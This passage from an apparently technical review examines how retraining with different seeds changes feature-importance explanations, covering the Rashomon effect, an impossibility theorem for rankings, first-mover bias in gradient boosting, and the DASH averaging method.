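The UCLouvain papers describe the models they study as large language models, but CamemBERT is tiny by 2026 standards and sorts texts into two classes instead of writing them. None of the experiments above retrained a large generative model. The best-supported conclusion is that changing the seed can substantially change explanations in small classifiers, and how much they change depends on the text, the class and the task.

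The experiments on language models may well underestimate the effect of complete retraining, because all the copies of CamemBERT started from the same pre-trained weights and the seed affected only the fine-tuning. Repeating the pre-training with different seeds would probably make the models less alike, just as full fine-tuning made them less alike than training only the final layers. Nobody does this routinely, mainly because of the computing time. At the speeds Bogaert and colleagues report, 200 fine-tuning runs take about 27 hours on one GPU. Pre-training took 13 days, so 200 repetitions one after another would take more than seven years.

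Explanations could be more or less stable for larger models. Bogaert and colleagues suspect that a list of one score per word is too simple to describe a complex model, and that this mismatch makes the explanation more sensitive to the seed. If so, larger models should have less stable explanations. The experiment with the missing "John" shows that the format can be at fault. On the other hand, a larger pre-trained model may need less adjustment for a given task, which would keep the copies more alike. Running the same protocol on models of several sizes would help to decide between these possibilities.

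Compatible inputs are also harder to define for generative models, because two copies of a chatbot rarely write the same paragraph, while copies of a classifier often choose the same class. A tester could compare only answers to multiple-choice questions, or the next word after a fixed beginning, and explain only that choice. Tests of large models will also use few seeds. The confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so it would be about four and a half times as wide with five seeds as with 100.

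## Why correlated features set faithfulness against stability

The two thermometer models, 2x₁ and 2x₂, are an extreme case of a common problem. Whenever features are correlated, models that rely on them in different proportions can be about equally accurate, so accuracy does little to determine which of these models training produces.

### Many models fit the data equally well

Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, criticised statisticians for relying almost exclusively on models that assume a particular process generated the data. According to Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, the Rashomon effect was one of Breiman's key arguments, because if many models are equally good,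 nobody can tell which one generated the data. Even choosing just five of 30 variables for a linear model gives 142,506 candidate sets.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class F whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a benchmark model:

R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε }

The Rashomon set is larger than the sets of equivalent models in the retraining experiments because it includes every good model in the class, even those no training run would find. The models in the retraining experiments all came from one training procedure run with different seeds.

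To measure how much a model relies on a feature, Fisher and colleagues scramble that feature's values and divide the resulting loss by the ordinary loss. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means its loss doubles. They report the lowest and highest ratios among the models in the Rashomon set.

A small example shows what correlation does to this range. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise of variance 1. Consider the models wx₁ + (2 − w)x₂, where w says how much of the work x₁ does. Their expected squared error is

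1 + 2(1 − ρ)(1 − w)²

If ρ is 0.99, the error is 1.00 for the model that uses both features equally (w = 1) and 1.02 for the model that uses only x₁ (w = 2). With a tolerance of 0.02, every w from 0 to 2 is in the Rashomon set, and reliance on x₁ ranges from 1 to 8.8. If ρ is 0, the same tolerance allows only values of w from 0.9 to 1.1.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) lists how much each good model relies on every feature. These lists can show that models relying heavily on x₁ rely little on x₂. Fisher and colleagues used their single-feature ranges to study COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict reoffending. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the main factors in its scores. They could not compute these ranges for neural networks.

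Equally accurate models can differ in more than their explanations. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models with equivalent accuracy on held-out data can behave differently once deployed.

### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues turned the Rashomon effect into a theorem about rankings. They write φⱼ(f) for the overall importance of feature j in model f, for example its average absolute SHAP value over many inputs, and j ≻ k for "j ranks above k". They define three properties:

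- A ranking is faithful to model f if j ≻ k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model.
- A ranking is complete if, for every pair of features, either j ≻ k or k ≻ j. Ties are not allowed.

The theorem assumes what they call the Rashomon property. For any two features j and k in a correlated group, there must be a model f with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and another model f′ with φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). If so, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete:

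1. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first. Suppose j ≻ k.
2. A stable ranking is the same for all models, so j ≻ k also holds for f′.
3. But f′ gives k the higher score, so a ranking that is faithful to f′ must have k ≻ j, which contradicts step 2. The same argument works if the ranking starts with k ≻ j.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. The Lean version of this core result assumes only the Rashomon property. While formalising their other results, they found and repaired two of their original assumptions that led to contradictions. A Lean proof can't show whether the assumptions are true of real training runs.

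The proof doesn't need completeness. By the definition above, faithfulness to f requires j ≻ k and faithfulness to f′ requires k ≻ j, so faithfulness and stability already conflict. Declaring a tie doesn't help, because f ranks j above k and a tie does not. Completeness matters only under a weaker definition, in which a faithful ranking must never reverse the model's order but may leave a pair undecided. Caraker and colleagues implicitly rely on this definition when they propose ties to resolve the conflict. Under it, any two of faithfulness, stability and completeness are compatible.

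In an appendix comparing their theorem with Arrow's theorem on voting, they acknowledge that their result alone establishes little, because the impossibility follows trivially from requiring one constant ranking for all models. It is harder to determine when real models have the Rashomon property and how much their rankings disagree.

### Which results need which assumptions

The main argument for the Rashomon property uses symmetry. If we could swap features j and k throughout the population without changing the distribution of the data, we could also swap them in any model without changing its accuracy. A model that scores j above k would then become one that scores k above j. For example, 2x₁ would become 2x₂. Neural networks, boosted trees and most other common model classes contain both versions.

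This argument does not depend on the correlation, so two uncorrelated features with exactly equal effects would also have the property. It would matter less for them because, as in the example above, good models can differ only slightly in how they use the features when ρ = 0. When ρ = 0.99, one good model can make no use of a feature that another depends on completely.

Although both models exist, training also may not find both. Caraker and colleagues argue that if training is random and treats the two features alike, each order has a probability of one half, though they call one step of this argument informal. Some training procedures aren't random. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, a program for training boosted trees, 50 different seeds all gave the same ranking. When they gave each run a different 80% of the data, the rankings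 disagreed again.

The numerical results need many more assumptions than the core theorem does. Caraker and colleagues use 16 axioms in all. Nine are enough for their formula for how unequally a boosted model scores correlated features, and only the results about averaging models and about what certifying stability requires need all 16. One important assumption is that a feature's score is proportional to the number of times the model's trees use it. On real data, the score per use had a standard deviation of 35% of its mean for the simplest trees and 66% for deeper ones, so Caraker and colleagues call their bounds order-of-magnitude predictions.

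### Why boosted trees favour the feature they choose first

Gradient boosting builds a model from many decision trees, one after another, with each new tree trained to predict the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree splits the data by feature values, for example separating applicants with incomes above $40,000 from those with incomes below it. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proposes that whichever correlated feature the first tree happens to split on gains a lasting advantage, because the remaining errors make later trees slightly more likely to split on it too.

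Their formula comes from a simple model of this process. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the first tree splits on x₁. The part of x₂ that x₁ can't predict is x₂ − ρx₁, which has variance 1 − ρ². The derivation treats every later tree as a contest in which x₁ has a signal of 1 and x₂ has only this remaining 1 − ρ². If the features share T splits in proportion to their signals, then

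n₁ = T / (2 − ρ²)

n₂ = (1 − ρ²)T / (2 − ρ²)

n₁ / n₂ = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

The scores are supposed to be proportional to the number of splits, so they have the same ratio as the split counts. When ρ is 0.9, the first feature should get 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26 times the score of the second.

The argument is weak because it assumes that x₁ keeps its full signal after the model starts using it. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂ and the first step subtracts a small amount ηx₁. This lowers the covariance between x₁ and the remaining error by η, but lowers that of x₂ by only ηρ. The next step would therefore choose x₂, and the two features would take turns. Trees may behave differently, because one split captures a feature only crudely and leaves more of its signal for later splits on the same feature. But the algebra doesn't establish this, so the case for a lasting advantage depends on experiments.

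Caraker and colleagues measured the ratio in 100-tree XGBoost models, trained with 30 seeds on artificial data with two groups of five correlated features.

| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Single-split trees | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
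| Depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The formula greatly overestimates the imbalance at high correlations. For single-split trees, the paper corrects it to 1/(1 − αρ²), where α is the share of a feature's signal that one split captures. Splitting a normally distributed feature in the middle captures 2/π, or about 64%, of its variance, and the best fit to the measurements was α = 0.60. The corrected formula fits reasonably well, but with α = 0.60 it approaches 2.5, not infinity, as ρ approaches 1. The paper's headline claim that the ratio diverges therefore applies to an idealised model, not to the trees that were measured.

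Tree depth matters as much as correlation. At depth 3, each tree can use several features from the group, which evens out the counts. At depth 10, the ratio is 2.23 even when ρ is 0.3, so most of the imbalance at that depth has a cause other than correlation.

The evidence for the lasting advantage itself is better. The first-mover paper tested a group of five equally important features, correlated at ρ = 0.9, with increasing numbers of trees. The largest share of the group's importance assigned to any one feature kept growing in a single boosted model, but not in an average of separately trained models with the same total number of trees.

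A second comparison in that paper provides weaker evidence. Rankings from a single model with about 15,000 trees were less reproducible than those from an ordinary tuned model, with an average correlation between runs of 0.938 against 0.958 when ρ was 0.9. Caraker and colleagues attribute this to the first-mover effect. But the gap was nearly as large when ρ was 0 (0.955 against 0.972) and there were no correlated features to produce that effect. The large model also made bigger prediction errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the first-mover effect.

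### Lasso and random forests

The first-mover argument applies only to models that learn in sequence. Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes some weights to exactly zero. Caraker and colleagues assume that lasso keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the rest, which makes the ratio infinite for any ρ above 0.

That claim is too strong. If the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise and ρ is below 1, the penalised problem has a single best solution, which by symmetry gives both features the same weight. In a finite sample, lasso may well drop one of two nearly identical features, but there is no general reason for it to do so when ρ is 0.3. Caraker and colleagues did not test their lasso result on data.

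A random forest trains its trees independently, each on a random sample of the data, and averages their predictions. No tree depends on another's errors, so equally useful features should be used about equally often. If a group has m features and the forest makes T splits on them, each feature gets about T/m splits, with random deviations of order √T. The ratio is therefore 1 + O(1/√T) and approaches 1 as the forest grows. Caraker and colleagues didn't test this prediction either.

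Even if it holds, the theorem still applies to random forests, because retraining can easily reverse the order of two scores like 0.501 and 0.499, whose ratio is close to 1. Random forests make the disagreement between models smaller, but they don't make a strict ranking stable.

### How often rankings flip on real data

The main example is a data set of 569 breast tumour samples with 30 measurements each. Many measurements are nearly redundant, such as a cell nucleus's radius, perimeter and area. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models and compared the average absolute SHAP values of each pair of features. The flip rate measures how often models rank the two features in a pair differently, and a rate of 50% is no better than a coin toss.

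| Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

A paper that ranks worst perimeter above worst area on the basis of one such model could easily have reported the opposite. High correlation alone doesn't cause flips, though. In the table, mean area and mean concave points are strongly correlated, but they differ enough in importance that their order doesn't change. Caraker and colleagues also found three correlated pairs in data on real loans from the company Lending Club, and none were unstable.

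Each of the 50 models was trained and tested on a different split of the data, so the seed alone didn't cause the 48%. But the worst pair still flipped about half the time when Caraker and colleagues used the same split for every model. Small neural networks trained on the same data disagreed even more, with 380 of the 435 pairs flipping over 10% of the time. SHAP's random sampling explains little of this, since it affected only 47 pairs when the researchers kept one network fixed.

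To see how common the problem is, they surveyed 77 public data sets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. For each, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds, computed SHAP values on a fixed set of up to 500 examples, and checked every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. They called a data set unstable if at least one of these pairs had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest. By this standard, 52 data sets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 77%.

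With only twenty models, the survey has a 32% chance of detecting a reversal that would occur in 10% of all possible retrainings. The chance rises to 60% for a reversal that would occur in 15% of retrainings, and to 97% for one that would occur in 30%. (The paper's text gives the chance at 10% as 60%, but its table shows that this figure belongs to 15%.) Caraker and colleagues conclude that 68% is a conservative lower bound and that the true figure is probably 75% to 85%.

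However, the survey can also classify a stable data set as unstable. A pair that only 5% of retrainings would reverse still has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable, and one pair counted this way is enough to classify the whole data set as unstable. With 20 independent pairs like this, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. Pairs in real data aren't independent, so this is only a rough illustration, but it means 68% is not necessarily a lower bound.

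Data sets with more features were also more often unstable. Instability appeared in 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the larger ones. Some of this difference may arise because more features create more pairs that could flip. The survey is good evidence that unstable pairs are common in benchmark data, but it doesn't show how often flips affect the top-ranked features, because it gives the same weight to a flip between two features near the bottom of the ranking.

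### How far the theorem reaches

Under the theorem, explanations are stable only if all models give identical rankings, which is far stricter than the similarity that retraining tests measure. Suppose one model computes 1.01x₁ + 0.99x₂ and another computes 0.99x₁ + 1.01x₂. Their importance scores are almost the same, and most people would call the explanations stable, but the rankings are reversed. Because the theorem rules out only a strict ranking, a training method that reliably gives correlated features almost equal weight could still produce explanations that are faithful and nearly stable.

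Measures that compare whole rankings can also give high scores when features constantly swap places. The artificial data in the first-mover paper has 50 features in ten groups of five. If the order of the groups never changed but the order within each group was random, the expected rank correlation between two models would still be 0.990. The general upper limit that Caraker and colleagues derive for two models with different first-chosen features would be 0.9994 here, which hardly restricts the correlation. Correlations can be much lower on real data. In the first-mover paper, the average between tuned models was only 0.376 on the breast cancer data, although some of that disagreement may come from the tuning, which could choose different settings in each run.

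When features j and k aren't interchangeable, the degree of conflict depends on how often trained models agree on their order. If a share p of trained models give j a higher score than k, a fixed ranking with j first agrees with that share of the models, while faithful rankings from two separate models disagree with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Share of models that favour j | Models the fixed ranking agrees with | Chance that two faithful rankings disagree |
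|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 32% |
| 95% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 2% |

The theorem applies to every row, because at least one model disagrees with the majority. But in the last row an explanation can almost fully satisfy both properties, while in the first row a fixed ranking is no better than a guess. Caraker and colleagues prove the result for the first row and show that p depends on the average gap between the two scores divided by the gap's standard deviation across models.

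It is less clear how different two features must be to avoid the problem. In one experiment with artificial data, Caraker and colleagues varied the features' correlation and the difference between their true effects, which averaged about 1. The table gives the flip rates.

| Correlation | No difference | Difference of 0.2 | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
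| 0.8 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

In these results, the stronger the correlation, the more unequal two features can be and still flip. But a second experiment in the same paper, also with a correlation of 0.9, found no flips once the difference reached 0.2, where the first found 48%. Caraker and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The general pattern makes sense, but these figures aren't reliable enough to determine whether a particular pair of features is safe from flips.

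The theorem is also about overall importance, while a refused applicant needs an explanation of one decision. The proof would still work for a single input's scores if different models ranked its features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues argue that such local rankings are on average at least as unstable as global ones, because averaging over inputs removes noise without changing the gap between features. But the gap for one applicant can differ from the overall gap. Income and debt may be equally important overall, yet income may rank first in every model for an applicant with an extreme income and ordinary debt.

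Caraker and colleagues' simulation of a lender suggests that the problem can still be serious for individuals. They used 25 models and five income features with a correlation of 0.7. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% got a different main reason from at least one model. They do not report whether all 25 models refused these applicants, so some of the reasons may differ because the models made different decisions.

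Conditional SHAP, the version based on conditional expectations, can remove much of the conflict over scores, but it may credit a feature that the model doesn't use, as with the thermometers. Caraker and colleagues claim that the impossibility still applies to conditional SHAP when the features have equal causal effects. This is true for strict rankings, because tiny differences could still reverse the order. But their experiment doesn't test the claim because, as they acknowledge, they used a different mode of the SHAP software.

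The theorem does not cover input stability, because its proof compares two models on the same input. A model can pass or fail an input-stability test regardless of how its retrained copies behave.

The theorem is also easy to confuse with an earlier one. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that methods that are "complete and linear", such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how some models behave. "Complete" here means that the scores add up to the change in output, and has nothing to do with ties. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe this as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both. The earlier theorem limits what we can learn from an explanation of a single model, even if nobody retrains it.

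## Averaging explanations over many models

If retraining can reverse the order of two features, one remedy is to average their importance scores over many models. This cancels much of the randomness that a single training run adds. The impossibility theorem still applies, so the average cannot meet every requirement. It may leave some pairs of features unranked, and it may not describe the model that people use.

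### How DASH works

Caraker and colleagues call their version DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. In its simplest form it has five steps:

1. Train M models on the same data with different random seeds. The recommended number is at least 25.
2. For each model, average the absolute SHAP values over a set of inputs, which gives one overall score per feature.
3. Average each feature's score over the M models.
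4. For each pair of features, test whether the gap between their averages is larger than chance would explain.
5. Rank the pairs that pass the test, and report the others as ties.

The test in step 4 uses

Z = |average difference between the two scores| / (s / √M)

where s is the standard deviation of that difference across the models. A pair is tied if Z is below 1.96, the usual 5% threshold. With only five models, which is what the recommended workflow uses for its first test, the correct threshold is 2.78. At 1.96, about 12% of truly tied pairs would pass.

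The ties are necessary because averaging stabilises scores but not always their order. If two features are equally important on average over all possible training runs, the gap between their averages shrinks as M grows, but either feature remains equally likely to rank higher.

Pairwise ties don't always divide the features into separate groups. Suppose three features have averages of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and s/√M is 0.06 for every pair. The first ties with the second and the second with the third (Z = 1.7 for both pairs), but the first ranks above the third (Z = 3.3).

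### How many models it takes

If the training runs are independent and the difference between two scores has variance σ² across models, the difference between their averages has variance σ²/M. If the true gap is Δ, the averages come out in the wrong order with a probability of about Φ(−Δ√M/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping this risk below 5% requires

M ≥ 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

The 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the point that a normal variable exceeds 5% of the time.

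The hardest case that Caraker and colleagues describe is ranking worst perimeter against worst area in the breast tumour data, where the order of the two features is close to random. Their average scores are 0.940 and 0.901, so Δ is 0.039. Caraker and colleagues put Δ/σ at about 0.15, which makes σ about 0.26. The formula gives 2.71/0.15², or about 120 models.

| Models averaged | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of the wrong order | Typical Z |
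|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 44% | 0.15 |
| 25 | 0.052 | 23% | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.037 | 14% | 1.06 |
| 120 | 0.024 | 5% | 1.64 |
| 350 | 0.014 | 0.3% | 2.81 |

With 120 models, the averages are in the right order 95% of the time, but Z is typically below 1.96, so DASH would usually report a tie. DASH needs about 350 models for Z to have an 80% chance of exceeding 1.96.

In the paper's own experiment, the flip rate between averages was 45% with ten models, 30% with 25 and zero with 50. Caraker and colleagues conclude that 50 models recover the true order, but they trained only 50, so there was apparently no second average of 50 to compare with the first. Their own test also classes the pair as a tie, with a Z of about 1.06.

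Passing the test also doesn't mean that individual models agree on the order. Caraker and colleagues state that the flip rate is at most about 2.5% once Z reaches 1.96, but that rate applies to the average. Their formula for a single model is Φ(−Z/√M), which gives 35% when Z is 1.96 and M is 25. Someone who runs the test and then explains a single model could easily see the opposite order.

Caraker and colleagues also prove that no unbiased way of combining M scores has lower variance than the plain average. Their proof uses a formula that holds for normally distributed scores, a reasonable assumption for their boosted trees. For such scores, the median would need 57% more models to be as stable as the average. The median can be better when a few training runs produce extreme scores, because a single failed run can shift an average by any amount.

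### How much stability it adds

In the first-mover paper, Caraker and colleagues test a more elaborate version. The method trains 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings, and each tree can use only 10% to 50% of the features. From the models with validation scores close to the best, it selects up to 30 that rely on the features as differently as possible and averages their SHAP values.

On the breast tumour data, this raised the average rank correlation between repeated runs from 0.376, for a single tuned model, to 0.925. Averaging 30 models that differed only in their seeds achieved 0.862, and averaging 30 accurate models with varied settings, chosen at random, achieved 0.919. Careful selection therefore added almost nothing over random selection from the accurate models. On artificial linear data with a correlation of 0.9, the full procedure and plain seed averaging both achieved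 0.977, compared with 0.958 for a single model.

The gain was larger on nonlinear data with the same correlation, where a single model scored 0.811, seed averaging 0.857 and the full procedure 0.887. With a correlation of 0.5 or less, neither kind of averaging helped much. Caraker and colleagues suggest that models of nonlinear data may learn different interactions between features, and averaging doesn't remove that disagreement.

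Averaging over models also leaves most of the variation that comes from the data. Caraker and colleagues combined seven artificial data sets with seven model seeds. Compared with a single tuned model, the full procedure reduced the variation due to the model seed by 86%, but the variation due to the data by only 31%. Another researcher could repeat the procedure on a new sample from the same population and get a different ranking.

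### Other ways to combine models

*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) and *RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also resample the data. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) keeps only the statements on which all good models agree. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) handles unstable predictions by allowing a group of models to return no prediction.

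| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashomon Importance Distribution | Every good model for each resample of the data | A distribution of importance for each feature | Ranges from different data sets overlap by 0.69, against less than 0.55 for methods that don't resample |
| Partial order | Every model with an error below a set limit | Only the orderings that all these models share | Avoids a false ranking in an example with a known answer |
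| Selective ensemble | Models trained with different seeds | A prediction or an abstention | Eliminates instability in predictions that ordinary ensembles only reduce |
| RoSHAP | Models refitted to resampled data | One score per feature | Puts 8 of 10 relevant features in its top 12, against 5 for a single SHAP run |

Donnelly and colleagues draw new data sets from the original by sampling its rows with replacement. For each one they find the whole Rashomon set and compute how much each model in it relies on feature j. They then combine the results:

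RIDⱼ(k) = average over resamples of the share of good models in which feature j has importance k or less

The method resamples the data because the Rashomon set, the set of good models, is unstable. Across resamples of one 124-row data set, its size ranged from ten models to over ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models did not depend on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model seemed to depend on it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the same reason for using this method, noting that replacing one observation can change an importance estimate.

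Laberge and colleagues illustrate partial orders with five neural networks trained on artificial data in which x₁ and x₂ play identical roles. At one input, the average SHAP scores are 3.90 for x₁ and 4.65 for x₂, which wrongly suggests that x₂ matters more. x₂ ranks first in four of the networks, but x₁ ranks first in the fifth, which has the second-lowest error, so the partial order does not rank one above the other. It does rank both above x₃, and x₃ above x₄, because those orderings hold in all five networks.

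Laberge and colleagues prove that every ordering in the partial order also holds in the average, so the partial order is the more cautious of the two. Its weakness is that a single good model that reverses a pair of features prevents it from ranking them. Checking a sample of trained models is not an adequate substitute for searching the whole set, because if 1% of good models reverse a pair, a sample of 25 has a 78% chance of missing them all. Laberge and colleagues can search the whole set for additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks.

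A selective ensemble tests whether its models' votes clearly favour one class, and abstains if they don't. With five models it always abstained, presumably because even a unanimous vote of five could occur by chance 6% of the time. With 20 models it abstained on 16.5% of cases in a German credit data set and 1.4% to 3.6% of cases in six others. Abstentions identify cases in which explanations may differ because the models' decisions differ, but they don't rank features.

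RoSHAP refits the model to each resample and adds up each feature's absolute SHAP values. The score is

RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) × m²/s

where P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature gets zero, m is the median of its other totals, and s is the standard deviation of all its totals. In the main simulation, which had 600 observations and 1,000 features, a single SHAP run gave zero to the most informative feature of all. (The paper says that this run placed four relevant features in its top 12, but its table shows a fifth in twelfth place.) Ten resamples found as many relevant features in the top 12 as 1,000 did, although the lowest-ranked relevant feature fell from 85th place to 317th.

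Xiang and colleagues compare RoSHAP with single runs of other methods, but not with a plain average over the same resamples, so the benefit may come from the averaging rather than the formula. The formula also changes what the score means. A feature with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 10, while one with a median of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.8 scores 5, despite contributing twice as much. Xiang and colleagues leave the randomness of the model itself to future work. Refitting on different rows probably captures some of it, but the method can't separate it from the effect of changing the rows.

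### What the average is faithful to

For the thermometer models A (2x₁) and B (2x₂), the explanations at the input (1, 1) are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so their average is (1, 1). This average predicts that deleting either feature lowers the output by 1. In model A, deleting x₁ lowers the output by 2 and deleting x₂ does nothing, and in model B the effects are reversed. The infidelity of (1, 1) is therefore 1 for both models, compared with 0 for each model's own explanation and 4 for the other model's. The average describes neither model accurately, but it is more faithful to each than the other model's explanation.

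It does describe the ensemble that averages the two outputs. That ensemble computes x₁ + x₂, and deleting either feature lowers its output from 2 to 1. The same holds for any set of models if the explanation method is linear in the model, as Laberge and colleagues note for SHAP and for a variant of integrated gradients:

φ((A + B)/2) = (φ(A) + φ(B))/2

A bank that deploys the ensemble gets an explanation faithful to the system making the decisions, and with enough models the scores will hardly change when the bank retrains them. The ensemble may also predict better. In Laberge and colleagues' example, the five networks had errors between 0.47 and 0.62, and the average of their predictions had an error of 0.42.

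Averaged scores explain the ensemble only if they keep their signs. Suppose one model computes x₁ + x₃ and another computes x₁ − x₃. Their ensemble does not depend on x₃, and the signed scores for x₃ cancel. The simple version of DASH takes absolute values before averaging, so it can score x₃ as high as x₁. The version in the first-mover paper avoids this problem by averaging signed values. The ensemble must also average the same quantity that the scores explain, which for boosted classifiers is usually the log-odds, not the probability.

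If the bank deploys only one of the models, the average no longer explains its decisions. Caraker and colleagues stress that DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged and say that it describes what a class of models learns, yet they also propose using it to explain individual refusals. When income and debt-to-income ratio are tied, they would have the lender say that the two are "jointly the primary risk factors". If the deployed model relies only on income, that notice is wrong about the decision, and an applicant who pays off debts in response will gain nothing.

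They credit DASH with zero unfaithfulness for tied features, but DASH earns this score only because a tie never contradicts any model's order, so a method that declared every feature tied would do equally well. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values next to the average, with a warning about instability.

An average also depends on which models go into it. Averaging over seeds describes the average result of one training procedure, even if no single run resembles that average, as with A and B. The full version of DASH describes XGBoost models that have to spread their reliance across correlated features because each tree is given only a few features. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that this spreads the credit more evenly by design. The Rashomon Importance Distribution gives equal weight to every good model for a given resample, including models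 that ordinary training would never find.

Donnelly and colleagues want to learn about the process that generated the data, not about any particular model, so an average over many models is clearly more useful to them than a faithful account of one. They looked for genes that predict the level of HIV in infected cells. The gene they rated most important, LINC00486, had a 78.4% probability of having importance above zero, and no earlier work had linked it to HIV.

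Their guarantee assumes, however, that models whose errors resemble those of the true process also rely on features in a similar way. This assumption can fail when two features, x₁ and x₂, are nearly identical. If the outcome is 2x₁, a model that predicts 2x₂ has almost the same error but gives all the importance to x₂ instead of x₁.

### The cost in training runs and undecided pairs

The full version of DASH takes about 3.2 times as long as the usual workflow, which already trains 30 models to choose the best settings. The increase is much larger for someone who would otherwise train a single model. To save work, Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and adding more, up to 25, only while some pairs remain in doubt. They estimate this needs about 12 models on average, but admit that testing repeatedly requires stricter thresholds than the ones they use. Donnelly and colleagues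 used 738 resamples in the HIV study to estimate each probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

These numbers are manageable for a small language model. At the speed of the CamemBERT experiments, 25 fine-tuning runs would take about three and a half hours.

Ties also have a drawback. DASH does not rank tied features, so five tied features are left with 120 possible orders. In Caraker and colleagues' simulation of a lender, averaging 25 models gave every refused applicant a stable main reason, but income features were tied in 12.3% of cases. The lender could report the tied features as a group, but that would be less helpful to an applicant who wants to know what to change. The perfect stability is also less impressive than it sounds, since the simulation apparently had no second set of 25 models to check against.

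### Showing the spread

A researcher can show how much explanations vary instead of reducing them to one. The UCLouvain researchers recommend a box plot of each word's scores across seeds, Donnelly and colleagues draw similar ranges for each feature, and the first-mover paper plots average SHAP values with error bars of one standard deviation. These plots let a reader see that a feature's score is uncertain without accepting a judgment about which features are tied.

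Condensing the spread into a single number is riskier. The first-mover paper divides the standard deviation of a feature's SHAP values across models by the feature's importance, and calls the result the Feature Stability Index. On artificial data, the index's rank correlation with true importance was about −0.99, so it added little to the importance scores. The paper then labels features "robust drivers" if they have above-median importance and a below-median index, however unstable the features are overall. On the breast tumour data, worst perimeter and worst area received this label, although which of the two ranks higher is close to random.

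Separate box plots can also mislead, because they hide how the scores vary together. If half the models give two features scores of (2, 0) and half give (0, 2), the plots look the same as if half gave (2, 2) and half gave (0, 0). But the two scores always add up to 2 in the first case, and to either 4 or 0 in the second. Wide, overlapping boxes can also make an ordering look doubtful when all the models agree on it. In Laberge and colleagues' example, x₁ and x₂ had the most variable scores, yet every network ranked them above x₃.

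Also showing the total for each correlated group solves the first problem, and drawing a line for each model solves both. If one of the models is in use, its line can be a different colour, so that an applicant or auditor can see what that model did and how easily another training run could have given a different answer.

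## Whether stability is a requirement of its own

Averaging explanations over 25 models makes them more stable, but it requires training all 25, and the average may not describe the model in use. Whether averaging is worthwhile depends on why we want stability. Some researchers want it in addition to faithfulness. Others reply that when two models have different explanations, each explanation may be right about its own model. Still others see instability as a sign of unfaithfulness, which would make a stability test one more test of faithfulness.

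### When a different seed gives a different reason

Bogaert and colleagues argue that in the extreme case where the explanations of equivalent models are spread evenly over all the possibilities, choosing any one explanation would be completely arbitrary. Suppose a text has ten words and each ranks first for a tenth of the random seeds. Someone who has seen one model's explanation then has a 10% chance of guessing the next model's top word, no better than picking a word at random.

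Real explanations vary less than that. Bogaert and colleagues want researchers to measure how much explanations depend on the seed, but they don't call a method defective just because its explanations vary. They even assume that the explanations reflect each model's reasoning fairly well.

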